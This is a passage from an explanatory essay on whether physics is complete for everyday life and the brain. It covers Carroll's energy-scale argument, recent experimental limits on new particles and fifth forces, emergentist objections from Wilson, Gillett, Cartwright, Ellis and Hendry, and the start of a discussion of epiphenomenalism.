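Physicists measure particle energies in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a voltage of one volt. An ion with a single charge gains or loses about 0.07 eV when it crosses the membrane of a resting nerve cell, where the voltage is about 0.07 volts.

| Process or limit | Energy in eV |
|---|---|
| Motion of one proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
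| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Binding of the electron in a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Upper limit for chemical and electrical reactions in organisms | 100 |
| Fusion of two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| Carroll's generous upper limit for everyday life | 10⁹ |
| Energy to which physicists have tested the Core Theory | 10¹¹ |
| Total energy of two colliding protons at the Large Hadron Collider | 10¹³ |

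Carroll takes 10¹¹ eV as the tested limit, rather than 10¹³, because a fast proton shares its energy among the many particles inside it. He sets the everyday limit at 10⁹ eV to include the nuclear reactions that make the Sun shine. The tested limit is a hundred times higher than that, and a billion times higher than the energies relevant to organisms. If the Core Theory broke down at the energies of brain chemistry while the framework stayed intact, physicists would have misjudged the theory's range by at least a factor of a billion.

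These figures are for the energy that one particle passes to another, so an object's total energy is irrelevant. A human brain uses about 20 joules every second, or more than 10²⁰ eV, but that energy is spread among roughly 10²⁷ particles. Adding more particles does not by itself bring any of them closer to the cutoff. The comparison assumes locality, meaning that each particle responds only to the fields where it is, whatever structure surrounds it.

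### Why the extra terms fade

Carroll uses dimensional analysis, a comparison of units, to show why the terms in the infinite series at the end of the equation should hardly matter in everyday life, even though the series seems an obvious place for unknown influences to enter.

Physicists often choose units in which the speed of light and Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, both equal 1. Mass then has the same units as energy, and length has the units of 1/energy. In these units, every term in the large square brackets must come out as energy to the fourth power. Carroll takes as an example a simple field φ, whose value has units of energy. Its potential energy is:

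V(φ) = ½m²φ² + c₃Λφ³ + c₄φ⁴ + (c₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (c₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …

Here *m* is the mass of the field's particle, and c₃, c₄ and so on are pure numbers. Since φ⁶ has units of energy to the sixth power, it must be divided by Λ². In a process with energy *E*, φ is roughly *E*, so the φ⁶ term is smaller than the φ⁴ term by a factor of about (*E*/Λ)². For a chemical reaction at 10 eV and a cutoff of 10¹¹ eV, this factor is 10⁻²⁰. Even at 10⁹ eV it is only 10⁻⁴, and later terms are smaller still.

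This reasoning works only if the numbers c₅, c₆ and so on are not enormous. Carroll expects them to be close to 1, which he says is usually the case in theories where physicists can calculate them. Similar expectations have failed elsewhere, so there is some reason for caution. The Higgs particle, for instance, is far lighter than this kind of reasoning suggests, a puzzle physicists call the hierarchy problem.

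But accelerators provide a check that does not depend on the expectation. Suppose that c₆ were 10²⁰, large enough for the φ⁶ term to matter in chemistry. In a collision at 10¹¹ eV, that term would be about 10²⁰ times larger than the φ⁴ term, and the results would be nothing like the predictions. Because the extra terms grow with energy, any term large enough to have a noticeable effect in a brain would have an overwhelming effect in an accelerator.

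### Unknown particles

Good agreement at high energies does not rule out new fields that are light and interact only weakly. Such a particle might be all around us and take part in the chemistry of conscious creatures. Carroll cites Philip Pullman's novel *The Amber Spyglass* for this idea.

Any particle that regularly affected nerve cells would have to interact with matter far more strongly than neutrinos do. About ten trillion neutrinos pass through each square centimetre near the Earth every second, yet only about one interacts with an atom in a given person's body over a lifetime.

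Particle physicists can look for such a particle, X, without knowing where to find one, because quantum field theory has a property called crossing symmetry. Suppose X can push an electron by exchanging a carrier particle, Y, with it. Crossing symmetry relates the amplitude for this process to the amplitude for another, in which an electron and its antiparticle, a positron, annihilate into a Y, which turns into an X and an anti-X. Rotating the Feynman diagram for the first process by ninety degrees gives the diagram for the second. So if X can affect the electrons in a brain, colliding electrons and positrons with enough energy should sometimes create it.

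The Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP) at the CERN laboratory ran from 1989 to 2000 and produced large numbers of Z bosons, which carry the weak nuclear force. A Z decays almost immediately, sometimes into neutrinos, which escape the detectors. Experimenters could still count the types of neutrino, because every additional way of decaying shortens the Z's life and lowers the peak rate at which collisions produce visible particles. From the measured rate, physicists at the four LEP experiments calculated that there were 2.9840 ± 0.0082 types of neutrino, compared with the three known types.

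Carroll uses that figure, but Janot and Jadach (2019) have since corrected it in *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP*. To turn a count of decays into a rate, the experimenters needed to know how many particles in the two beams had come close to each other. They estimated this from how often electrons and positrons glanced off one another. Janot and Jadach calculated that these glancing collisions should be about 0.05 per cent less frequent than previously thought. Together with an earlier correction for the way the beams disturbed each other, this changes the count to 2.9963 ± 0.0074, which agrees with three, whereas the old figure was two standard deviations below it. Since a new invisible particle would raise the count, the correction leaves slightly more room for one, by about a hundredth of a neutrino type.

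Carroll interprets the LEP count as ruling out any unknown particle that is lighter than half the Z's mass and interacts with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. The measurement does not fully support this, because it is based on Z decays and so limits only particles that a Z can decay into. If X and its carrier Y do not interact through the weak force, the Z will decay almost exactly as before, and the count will remain at three.

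Other searches cover particles of that kind. Carroll cites one at LEP for collisions that produced a photon and nothing else visible. Such a photon would indicate that something unseen had flown off the other way, balancing its momentum. At the Large Hadron Collider, the ATLAS experiment has looked for a single jet, or narrow spray of particles, with nothing visible on the opposite side. *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) uses the ATLAS results to set the strongest laboratory limits on new forces with ranges below 10 picometres, about a tenth of the width of an atom. Neither search requires the Z to decay into the new particles.

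Stars provide a better test for very light particles. Fiorillo, Lella and colleagues (2025), in *Leading bounds on micro- to picometer fifth forces from neutron star cooling*, studied five old neutron stars, the dense remnants of exploded stars. If protons and neutrons could emit a new light particle, it would carry heat out of the star, leaving the star dimmer than expected for its age. They found no sign of this. Their limit is more than ten times tighter than earlier ones from white dwarfs, the dense remnants of smaller stars. It applies to spinless particles that interact with protons and neutrons, and uncertainty about nuclear matter could shift the limit on the interaction by a factor of two or three.

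Other physicists look for the carrier itself. One candidate is the dark photon, a hypothetical relative of the ordinary photon. The studies cited in *The Dark Photon* (2026) include collisions between electrons and photons, precise tests of the electric force law in atoms, and measurements of Jupiter's magnetic field.

These searches don't produce a single number that covers every possible carrier, whereas the LEP count seemed to. But a particle that affected nerve cells would have to interact far more than a neutrino does, so even loose limits can exclude it.

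Present accelerators might not be able to produce particles heavier than about 10¹¹ eV. If such particles were all around us, however, astronomers would notice their gravity, so their total mass cannot exceed the known amount of dark matter. Carroll calculates that there could be at most about three particles with a mass of 10¹¹ eV per litre. At that density, a human brain would contain perhaps four at a time, among its 10²⁷ ordinary particles.

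### Limits on a fifth force

A field can also have noticeable effects when its individual particles are undetectable. Nobody has detected a graviton, the supposed particle of gravity, but the combined pull of the Earth's matter keeps people on the ground. A fifth force might likewise build up from many tiny contributions and act between neurons, or even between brains.

Physicists usually describe a possible fifth force by adding a term to the gravitational energy of two masses:

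V(r) = −(Gm₁m₂/r) × (1 + αe^(−r/λ))

Here α is the strength of the new force compared with gravity, and λ is its range, beyond which it weakens rapidly. The range is inversely proportional to the mass of the particle that carries the force, and a mass of 1 eV gives a range of about 0.2 micrometres. Most human cells are between 10 and 100 micrometres across.

Carroll took his limits from a review published in 2009, and experimenters have since improved on them. In *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law*, Lee, Adelberger and colleagues (2020) hung a platinum disc with a pattern of holes from a long fibre and rotated a similar disc beneath it. As the holes passed one another, gravity twisted the upper disc slightly back and forth. A thin metal foil between the discs blocked electric forces. Ordinary gravity accounted for all the twisting, even when the discs were only 52 micrometres apart.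 Any new force as strong as gravity must therefore have a range of less than 38.6 micrometres.

At shorter distances, physicists must account for the Casimir force, a quantum attraction between very close surfaces. In *Stronger limits on hypothetical Yukawa interactions in the 30-8000 nm range*, Chen, Tham and colleagues (2014) cancelled it by holding a gold-coated sphere just above a rotating disc of alternating gold and silicon sections, all covered by the same thin layer of gold. The Casimir force depends mainly on the surface, so it was the same over both materials. A force that depended on mass would have been stronger over the gold, which is much denser. They found no such difference, and improved on earlier limits by up to a thousand times. Their formula and noise level imply a limit of roughly 10⁷ times gravity at a range of one micrometre, where Carroll's older data allowed 10⁹.

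Gravity between small objects is so weak that a force millions of times stronger would still be tiny compared with electromagnetism. The electric repulsion between two protons is about 1.2 × 10³⁶ times their gravitational attraction. This ratio is the same at every distance, because both forces weaken with the square of the distance. Dividing 10⁹ by 1.2 × 10³⁶ gives Carroll's figure at one micrometre, a force about 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism. With the newer limit of 10⁷, the figure is about 10⁻²⁹.

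| Range of the force | Source of the limit | Maximum strength compared with gravity | Compared with the electric force |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 centimetre | Hanging-mass experiments | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 38.6 micrometres | Lee and colleagues | 1 | 10⁻³⁶ |
| 10 micrometres | Levitated microspheres | About 10⁶ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| 1 micrometre | Chen and colleagues | About 10⁷ | 10⁻²⁹ |
| 1 micrometre down to about 2 nanometres | Cooling of neutron stars | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |
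| Width of an atom, between electrons and nuclei | Light from atoms | About 10³⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The limit at 10 micrometres comes from *Optomechanical vector sensing of new forces at 6 micron separation* (Venugopalan, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), which measured forces on tiny spheres held up by light. To see what this limit allows between two nerve cells, suppose that each cell has a mass of a billionth of a gram and that their centres are 20 micrometres apart. Gravity pulls them together with a force of about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁵ newtons. The largest fifth force still allowed is a million times stronger, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ newtons. The electric field in a cell's membrane pushes on a single ion with about 1.6 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which is some ten million times stronger than the largest fifth force allowed on the whole cell.

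The limits on forces between electrons and nuclei are much weaker, because physicists must look for a small discrepancy in a system that electric forces dominate. The table uses the rough figure that Murata and colleagues give for atoms. *Testing Gravity and Predictions Beyond the Standard Model at Short Distances* (2023) reports tighter limits from hydrogen and its heavier form deuterium, between 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁷ times gravity. But even a force 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times as strong as the electric force would change the energy of an electron in hydrogen by only about 5 × 10⁻⁹ eV. Random heat motion at body temperature involves about 0.03 eV per molecule, several million times more.

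Most of these figures assume that the force is roughly proportional to mass. Carroll argues that this assumption misses few possible forces on ordinary matter, because a new force could act only on some combination of electrons, protons and neutrons, and experimenters can compare materials that contain them in different proportions. A force might instead depend on spin, a quantum property that makes many particles act like tiny magnets. Clayburn, Glassford and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds on Exotic Long-Range Spin-Spin Interactions*, looked for a force between spinning neutrons and protons in their apparatus and spinning electrons inside the Earth. They found that the number measuring the strength of one such force between electrons and neutrons is at most 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸, compared with about 0.09 for the electric force between two protons. Because the electrons were deep in the Earth, this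 result applies to long-range forces and would not rule out one that died away within a cell.

### Hints of new physics

Physicists sometimes report signs of a new force. *Illuminating the dark universe in the multi-messenger era* (2026) reviews several hints and finds no conclusive evidence so far. One hint is unusual behaviour in the decays of excited nuclei, which some physicists attribute to a new particle called X17, with a mass of about 1.7 × 10⁷ eV. If X17 exists, the force it carries would have a range of about 10⁻¹⁴ metres, a ten-thousandth of the width of an atom. Creating the particle would take over a hundred thousand times more energy than any chemical reaction in a brain can supply.

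Recent work on atoms is more relevant because it involves electrons with energies of a few electronvolts. Experimenters compare the light absorbed by different isotopes of an element, which have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. The simplest theory predicts that a graph of the differences for two colours of light will be a straight line, and a new force between electrons and neutrons would bend it. In 2025 Wilzewski and colleagues published a graph for calcium that is not straight. But differences in the structure of the nuclei can also bend the line, so the result does not establish a new force. Murata and colleagues use this and similar work to limit the strength of such a force to about 10²⁹ times gravity. If all of the bend came from a new force, its strength could be at most about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of the electric attraction.

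### Earlier claims that physics was complete

Physicists have thought before that they were nearly finished. The blog post *Physics of Everday Life* (2019) asks whether the leading minds of many periods, including the ancient Greeks and the physicists after Newton, would have made Carroll's claim. A reader adds that in the 1870s Philipp von Jolly, a physics professor, advised the young Max Planck against studying physics, saying that almost everything in it had already been discovered. Planck went on to start the quantum revolution. Carroll acknowledges that the history of physics is "rife with premature claims".

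He replies that in 1900 it would have been easy to name everyday facts that physics could not explain, such as why the Sun shines or why tables are solid. He says there is no such example today, and that a single one would refute him. Several readers of his blog were unconvinced. One pointed out that few physicists in 1900 regarded the solidity of tables as a serious problem. Another, commenting on *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge*, imagined scientists who had never discovered quantum mechanics. They could study photosynthesis for years and assume it was merely complicated, without suspecting that their basic physics was wrong.

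Biology is so complicated that new physics could go unnoticed there, so the lack of any obvious conflict with the Core Theory is weak evidence. The comparison of energies is stronger evidence, because physicists have tested the electrons and forces found in living things at energies far above those in any living thing. Nobody could have made this comparison in 1900, when physicists had hardly begun to explore the inside of the atom, which explains why tables are solid.

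The 2019 post also objects that everyday life changes, since people now rely on satellite navigation, which must account for relativity. But Carroll defines everyday life by energy and the strength of gravity, and the Core Theory already includes the relativity that satellite navigation needs. Future technology could use physics outside the Core Theory, but that would not show that such physics operates in brains.

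The physicist Paul Dirac made a claim of completeness that has held up. In 1929 he wrote that the laws needed for most of physics and "the whole of chemistry" were completely known, although the equations were too hard to solve. Wilczek says this claim "looks better than ever". Physicists have since discovered the neutron, quarks and the Higgs particle, but none of these gave chemists a new force to include when they calculate how atoms bond. Like Carroll's claim, Dirac's was about a limited range of phenomena, whereas von Jolly was talking about physics in general.

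The history is most troubling for the first step of Carroll's argument. Quantum mechanics replaced the framework Newton's successors had used, rather than just adding forces to their list. Even so, the old framework still works for planets and billiard balls, where they had tested it. Quantum field theory should similarly survive any future revolution as an accurate account of the atoms and molecules on which physicists have tested it. Carroll needs it to hold for those same atoms when they are part of a conscious brain.

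## The emergentist case: laws that apply only in complex wholes

Emergentists doubt that atoms must behave the same way in a conscious brain as they do everywhere else. Broad gave the view its classic form in 1925. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, he held that nobody could deduce a whole's characteristic properties, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in other wholes.

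Carroll takes the opposite view. In a 2016 blog post, *Consciousness and Downward Causation*, he applies locality to electrons in nails, brains and interstellar space. Downward causation, the influence of a whole on its parts, would violate locality. Carroll accepts that experiments could prove him wrong. Emergentists disagree about what such experiments would find if they compared an electron in a brain with one in a rock when both have exactly the same fields around them.

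### New powers and new interactions

Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong's *The Metaphysics of Emergence* (2005) treats an emergent property as a basic property of a composite thing. On their view, the brain as a whole has such a property, and the properties of its particles do not add up to it. Wilson's *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) quotes their claim that an emergent property gives the thing that has it causal capacities that "go beyond the summation of capacities" that come directly from the thing's microstructure.

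On their account, emergence takes time. Particles first become organised in a certain way, which causes the emergent state, and that state then helps cause what the particles do next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this kind of account to Mill, who also saw emergence as a causal process, whereas Broad described a relation between a whole and its parts at a single time. An electron in a rock would have the same hidden tendency to help produce an emergent state as an electron in a brain, but in the rock the tendency would never take effect. In a brain, the electron would help produce a state such as thirst, which might then alter the electron's path.

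Wilson calls a feature strongly emergent if it depends on a physical state that exists at the same time but has at least one power that the state lacks. This definition excludes epiphenomenal experience, which has no powers. One objection is that the new power "collapses" into the physical state. If a brain state always produces thirst, and thirst makes the arm move, then the brain state seems to have the power to move the arm too. Wilson answers that the brain state has this power only derivatively, because it produces the thirst that makes the arm move.

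On Wilson's preferred version, the new power comes at least partly from a new, non-physical fundamental interaction. In her book *Metaphysical Emergence* (2021), she argues that such an interaction could show up as an apparent failure of a conservation law. Suppose the known fields should give an electron 0.070 eV as it moves between two points. It always gains that amount in a rock, but it gains 0.071 eV in a brain. If experimenters could trace the extra 0.001 eV to no known source, they could either give up the conservation of energy or posit a new fundamental interaction.

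Physicists once faced a similar choice. When a neutron decays, the emitted electron usually carries less energy than the decay releases. Niels Bohr was prepared to consider that energy is not conserved in such events. Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carries away the rest, and Enrico Fermi built that particle into a theory of a new interaction. Pauli and Fermi were right. But the new interaction acts on single neutrons regardless of how complex their surroundings are. The episode therefore shows how physicists might detect a configurational law, one that applies only in complex wholes, but it doesn't make the existence of such a law more likely.

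### Wholes that give their parts new powers

In *Reduction and Emergence in Science and Philosophy* (2016), Carl Gillett contrasts two views of what happens when parts combine. On the simple view, the laws that hold for parts in small groups also account for everything the parts do in large ones. On the conditioned view, parts sometimes have extra powers only because they belong to a certain whole. The whole is made up of its parts and determines which powers they have, but Gillett thinks it is a mistake to picture it as pushing them around.

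Gillett calls this downward determination "machresis". Unlike one ball hitting another, it takes no time and transfers no energy. An electron in a rock would turn only as much as the surrounding fields make it turn, but an identical electron in a brain might turn slightly further because it was part of a group of nerve cells firing together, even though the group exerted no force on it.

An experimenter who recorded only the electron's path could not tell Gillett's theory from O'Connor and Wong's, because both allow the same deviation and differ only in how they explain it. Even if the whole transfers no energy, an electron that speeds up must get the extra energy from somewhere.

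A whole can behave in new ways without its parts having new powers. Luu and Meißner (2019), in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective*, describe helium-6, a nucleus we can think of as helium-4 with two extra neutrons. Two neutrons do not stay together, and neither do helium-4 and one neutron, but helium-4 and two neutrons do. Attractions too weak to bind any pair can together bind all three. A law about pairs can therefore explain behaviour that no pair displays. Gillett needs cases in which even that kind of explanation fails.

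Nancy Cartwright doubts completeness for a different reason. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that the laws of physics hold only where something, usually an engineer, has arranged a few stable components and shielded them from outside disturbance. She calls such an arrangement a "nomological machine". One of her examples, taken from Otto Neurath, is a banknote blowing about in a Vienna square. Nobody can calculate where it will land. Most physicists assume that Newton's laws govern it anyway, but Cartwright thinks the evidence from shielded experiments does not justify that assumption.

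Cartwright's view does not require a special law for brains. If a rock is simple enough for physicists' models to fit, an electron inside it will behave as those models predict. But no model covers all the influences in a warm, wet brain at once, so the known laws might leave open what an electron does there.

Ellis quotes the physicist Philip Anderson's review of Cartwright's book, which discusses a fluid heated from below. A specialist knows the fluid's equations of motion "to a gnat's eyelash" and knows from them that nobody can predict the details of the flow. So even if the laws completely govern a falling banknote, one would expect to be unable to predict where it will land. This removes one reason to doubt the laws, but it does not answer Cartwright's question about what positive evidence there is for them outside the laboratory. Electronic devices work in pockets and cars, but she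 could reply that engineers manufactured and sealed their chips so that the laws would hold inside.

### Crystals and transistors

Ellis looks for evidence in solids, which are much easier to study than brains. The atoms in a silicon crystal form a lattice, a pattern that repeats in every direction. Electrons move through the lattice as waves, and the repeating pattern limits them to certain bands of energy, with gaps in between. These gaps make silicon a semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity under some conditions and blocks it under others.

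The lattice also vibrates. When one atom moves, it pulls on its neighbours, and a wave travels through the crystal. According to quantum mechanics, the wave can gain or lose energy only in fixed amounts, each called a phonon. Physicists treat phonons as particles because electrons and neutrons bounce off them. Ellis quotes the physicist Stephen Blundell, who considers phonons as real as electrons, which are disturbances too. Yet a phonon cannot exist without a crystal or other matter to vibrate.

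A transistor is a switch made of a semiconductor. A voltage on one part, the gate, changes the energy of the electrons nearby. Once this voltage passes a threshold, a channel opens and current flows. The voltage changes as a computer runs its program, so the electrons have a time-dependent potential, meaning that their stored energy at a given place changes over time. A different program would make different electrons flow. Ellis concludes that the program, which is a feature of the whole computer, controls the electrons.

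He sets out the physics in detail. The starting point is the standard formula for the total energy of the electrons and ions in a solid. An ion here is an atom without its outermost electrons. In outline, the formula is:

H = T(ions) + T(electrons) + V(ion–ion) + V(electron–ion) + V(electron–electron)

The T terms are energies of motion, and the V terms are the energies of electrical attraction and repulsion. To describe a transistor, Ellis changes this formula step by step. He separates electrons that can move through the crystal from those tightly bound to ions. He holds the ions still while working out what the electrons do, a shortcut called the Born–Oppenheimer approximation, which works because ions are thousands of times heavier. He ignores the repulsion between electrons to find the energy bands, and then adds phonons and the effect of impurities. Finally, he adds a term for the gate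 voltage V at the position **r** of each electron, where *e* is the electron's charge:

H(gate) = Σ eV(**r**, t)

Physicists need higher-level concepts to choose these steps. Ellis regards such concepts as a mark of strong emergence and argues that physicists could never do without them. In the basic formula, moving every particle a centimetre to the left leaves the energy unchanged, so no place is special. A crystal, however, has atoms in some places and gaps in others. If physicists start from a theory in which no place is special and average out the small details in the same way everywhere, the result cannot single out any place. Ellis infers that the microphysics is causally incomplete until someone adds a term that describes the lattice.

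He is right about averaging, but this does not show that the basic physics is incomplete. An equation describes a particular object only when someone supplies the conditions. Newton's law of gravity favours no direction, yet the Earth orbits in a particular plane because of how the solar system formed. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, makes a similar point about a fridge magnet, which loses its magnetism above roughly 450 °C. One equation covers both the magnetised and the unmagnetised states. As the magnet cools, the equation still favours no direction, but the atoms' tiny magnets line up in one. In a crystal, the positions of the ions single out particular directions, and the original formula already includes those positions.

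The gate voltage looks like an addition to the physics only because the original formula leaves out the rest of the computer. Other transistors put electric charges on the gate, and those charges produce the voltage. If the formula included the charges and their sources among its particles, its V terms would already cover their effect on the electrons. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, gives a simpler example of a large object affecting small ones. Slowly pushing a piston into an insulated cylinder of gas raises the average energy of the molecules. The piston does this through ordinary collisions, just as the program controls electrons through ordinary electrical forces. In both cases the whole changes the conditions to which the basic equations apply, but not the equations themselves.

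Ellis considers a version of this objection, that the positions and momenta of all particles, together with the forces between them, seem to determine everything that follows. He replies that quantum events are partly random and that tiny influences can have large effects. He cites the physicist Michael Berry's estimate that after about 120 collisions, a billiard ball's path would depend on the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the universe. But neither reply gives a role to anything beyond physics, since completeness allows for chance and Berry's example suggests that physical details matter more than anyone could keep track of.

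Ellis's other reply is about explanation. The Arctic cod lives in water below 0 °C and makes proteins that stop its blood from freezing. The cold sea explains why the fish has the genes for those proteins, and a list of every atomic collision in its ancestors would not reveal this. Ellis grants that "of course you could trace the micro events", but says this would record what happened without explaining why. That is a good reason to keep biology as a separate science, but it is not evidence of a configurational law, because every mutation and death in the cod's history could still have followed ordinary physics.

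Part of the disagreement comes from Ellis's broad use of "strong emergence". Patterson (2018) observes that metaphysicians often call weak what physicists call strong. McLaughlin (2024), in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, says that solid-state physicists certainly do not use the term in Wilson's strong sense. Wilson does not rely on solids. In her *Replies* (2024), she discusses order parameters, which measure how orderly a system is, as magnetisation does in a magnet. Some philosophers say order parameters give a system new ways to vary. Wilson finds that in each case either the variables already existed at the small scale and merely took new values, or the order parameter only describes the order.

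### The shape of a molecule

The philosopher of chemistry Robin Hendry offers evidence from a system much smaller than a transistor. A molecule of ethanol, the alcohol in wine, contains two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. So does a molecule of dimethyl ether, a gas at room temperature. The molecules differ only in how the atoms are connected. In ethanol the oxygen is bonded to a carbon and a hydrogen, and in dimethyl ether it is bonded to both carbons.

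A quantum description of either molecule begins with the same nine nuclei, 26 electrons and electrical forces, so the full energy formula is identical for both. Hendry infers that the formula does not determine a molecule's structure. He adds that the exact energy states of an isolated molecule share the formula's symmetry, so they favour no direction in space. Real molecules, however, have definite shapes, and many are positively charged at one end and negatively charged at the other.

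Chemists get around this with the Born–Oppenheimer approximation. They place the nuclei where experiments indicate, hold them still, and calculate what the electrons do. Hendry objects that this method assumes the structure that physics was supposed to explain. He suggests that the molecule as a whole may constrain the motion of its own electrons and nuclei, which would be downward causation. If he is right, an electron in ethanol obeys a law that nobody could derive from forces between pairs of particles, and emergentists would have a precedent for a similar law in the brain.

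Quantum mechanics allows an isolated molecule to be in a superposition, a state that combines many possible arrangements of its nuclei, yet chemists always find one definite arrangement. In *The Problem of Molecular Structure Just Is the Measurement Problem* (2024), Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert reply that this is the same puzzle as why any quantum measurement has a single outcome, and that whatever solves the general problem will also solve the chemical one.

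Decoherence is part of their answer. Air molecules and light constantly strike a molecule and carry away information about where its nuclei are. Interference between the different arrangements of nuclei then becomes unobservable very quickly, and each arrangement behaves as if the others were absent. Collapse theories and many-worlds theories differ on what happens to the others, but none of them requires a force that exists only in chemistry.

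Franklin and Seifert's argument is stronger than Hendry's. The identical formulas of ethanol and dimethyl ether pose no special difficulty, since the same particles can start out in different arrangements, and turning one molecule into the other takes a lot of energy. Explaining why molecules have definite shapes is harder, and physicists do not agree on how to do it. Hendry has therefore found a real gap, but it applies to a single particle in a detector as much as to a molecule. The gap could help an emergentist only if the solution turned out to involve complex wholes or consciousness.

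### What effective theories can show

The physicists Luu and Meißner argue that effective field theories support weak emergence and leave no place for strong emergence. Their main example is the atomic nucleus. Protons and neutrons consist of quarks held together by gluons, but nuclear physicists usually ignore both and work with protons, neutrons and the pions that pass between them. The symmetries of the quark theory determine which interactions can appear in the nuclear theory. Physicists get the strengths of those interactions from experiments or calculate them from the quark theory. Luu and Meißner conclude that anything the nuclear theory predicts, however surprising, also follows in principle from the quark theory.

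Physicists have compared one of the emergentist examples with a deeper theory. In the 1930s Werner Heisenberg, Hans Euler and Bernhard Kockel described low-energy light as if particles of light could bounce directly off one another. In the deeper theory of light and electrons, particles of light can affect each other only through charged particles. The full calculation from that theory, done in 1951, agreed with the simpler description for low-energy light. The direct interaction, which had looked like a new law, therefore followed from the laws of the deeper theory.

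Ellis answers that physicists who study solids often build an effective theory at the higher level as if they did not know the lower one, so its success doesn't show whether they could have derived it. When they attempt a derivation, they bring in knowledge of the whole. He quotes the physicist Anthony Leggett, who says that nobody has come close to deriving even Ohm's law, the rule relating voltage to current, without assumptions they would hardly have made unless they already knew the answer. Ellis also cites the philosopher Jonathan Bain, who argues that the laws of an effective theory cannot be deduced from those of the high-energy theory beneath it.

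Both sides claim support from Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*, a favourite of emergentists. Anderson wrote that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not mean being able to "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". Luu and Meißner point out that he also said he fully accepted reductionism. They read his remark about reconstructing the universe as a claim about what people can calculate in practice, which fits weak emergence.

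The same reading suits Ellis's examples, since exact equations can fix a result and still be too hard to solve.

Luu and Meißner's argument also has a gap. They report that nuclear calculations of this kind now extend to nuclei with about 50 protons and neutrons. Calling the behaviour of larger systems "deducible in principle" means trusting that the same laws hold however many particles there are and however they are arranged. That trust is reasonable for a lump of iron, since nothing in its behaviour suggests otherwise. An emergentist about consciousness questions it only for brains, and no effective theory of nuclei or light can settle that question without assuming that brains follow the same laws as everything else.

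### A prediction without a size

Luu and Meißner also complain that strong emergence is untestable. They know of no prediction it has made, and say that its defenders could always explain away a failure, so it "does not appear worthier than astrology". This complaint is unfair to configurational laws. A law that made calcium ions drift faster in living brains would have measurable consequences, and so would the energy mismatch that Wilson describes.

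The complaint is fairer when applied to the theories philosophers have actually proposed. O'Connor and Wong, Wilson, Gillett and Cartwright do not say how large a deviation to expect, or how complex a system must be before one appears. If experimenters found nothing in a slice of brain tissue, an emergentist could say that the slice was too small or the instruments were not sensitive enough.

Even a positive result might not involve the mind. McLaughlin asks why a new interaction that occurred only in brains should be a force of will rather than a physical force that depends on how particles are arranged. The arrangement of the nerve cells might produce the whole effect, while the decision merely accompanied it. Physics would then still be complete, if "physical" just means non-mental.

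Wilson thinks the existing arguments that consciousness is strongly emergent fail, although it may still turn out to be, and she does not claim that science has found strong emergence in the brain. But she does think there is good reason to believe in strongly emergent free will. It seems to people that they choose freely and that the laws governing their particles do not settle their choices, and she holds that nobody has yet given sufficient reason to dismiss this appearance. McLaughlin thinks the evidence for quantum field theory is sufficient reason to dismiss it, mainly because the theory allows only local interactions.

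Wilson's book, as McLaughlin quotes it, calls the existence of configurational interactions an "open empirical question" that depends on "as yet unconducted experiments". The other emergentists could agree. Physicists have tested their laws on colliding particles, atoms and solids, and physiologists have recorded the electrical activity of single nerve cells. But nobody has tracked the particles in a working brain closely enough to check whether the known laws account for all their movements.

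## The view that physics is complete and consciousness is still not physical

Suppose experimenters tracked the particles in a working brain and found that every one moved as the Core Theory predicts. This would refute the view that a decision can deflect an ion from its predicted path. But epiphenomenalists expect this result, and Russellian monists can accept it too, because they hold that physics describes what matter does and that experience is part of matter's intrinsic nature. Both groups can accept that physics is complete and still deny that this settles what consciousness is.

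### Laws that add experience to physics

*Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers 2003) uses the term "psychophysical laws" for the extra basic laws that Chalmers believes connect brain states with experiences. One of them might imply that anyone whose brain is in a certain state tastes coffee. No deeper principle would explain the law, just as none explains the most basic laws of physics. According to epiphenomenalism, the laws run only from brain states to experiences.

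Because of these laws, an exact duplicate of a person's brain would have the same experiences, but nobody could deduce those experiences from the brain's physics. Chalmers treats this combination as a general model of strong emergence, and epiphenomenalism fits it.

Chalmers compares adding psychophysical laws to nineteenth-century physicists' decision to accept electromagnetism as basic instead of explaining it in terms of older physics. The review *David Chalmers, The Character of Consciousness* points out that physicists added electromagnetism partly because they needed it to predict their observations correctly, but that psychophysical laws would not improve any such prediction unless someone could visit worlds that lack experience and report back.

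The usual objection to epiphenomenalism is that it implies pain does not cause a hand to pull back from a flame. Chalmers replies that people only ever observe pain followed by withdrawal. They would observe the same sequence if one brain state caused both, much as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. He also thinks epiphenomenalism is compatible with evolution, because natural selection could favour certain brain states for their effects on behaviour, and the psychophysical laws would produce the experiences as a by-product.

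Epiphenomenalists find it harder to explain why experiences suit behaviour so well. In a world with the same physical history as ours, but with laws that make burns feel delightful, people who were burned would still scream, pull their hands away and say that it hurt. Chalmers admits that on the epiphenomenalist view, it seems "something of a lucky coincidence" that our laws match experience to behaviour better than that. An epiphenomenalist could argue that matching laws are more natural, but would have to show why. Chalmers concludes that the view is coherent but inelegant.

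### Experience as what matter is

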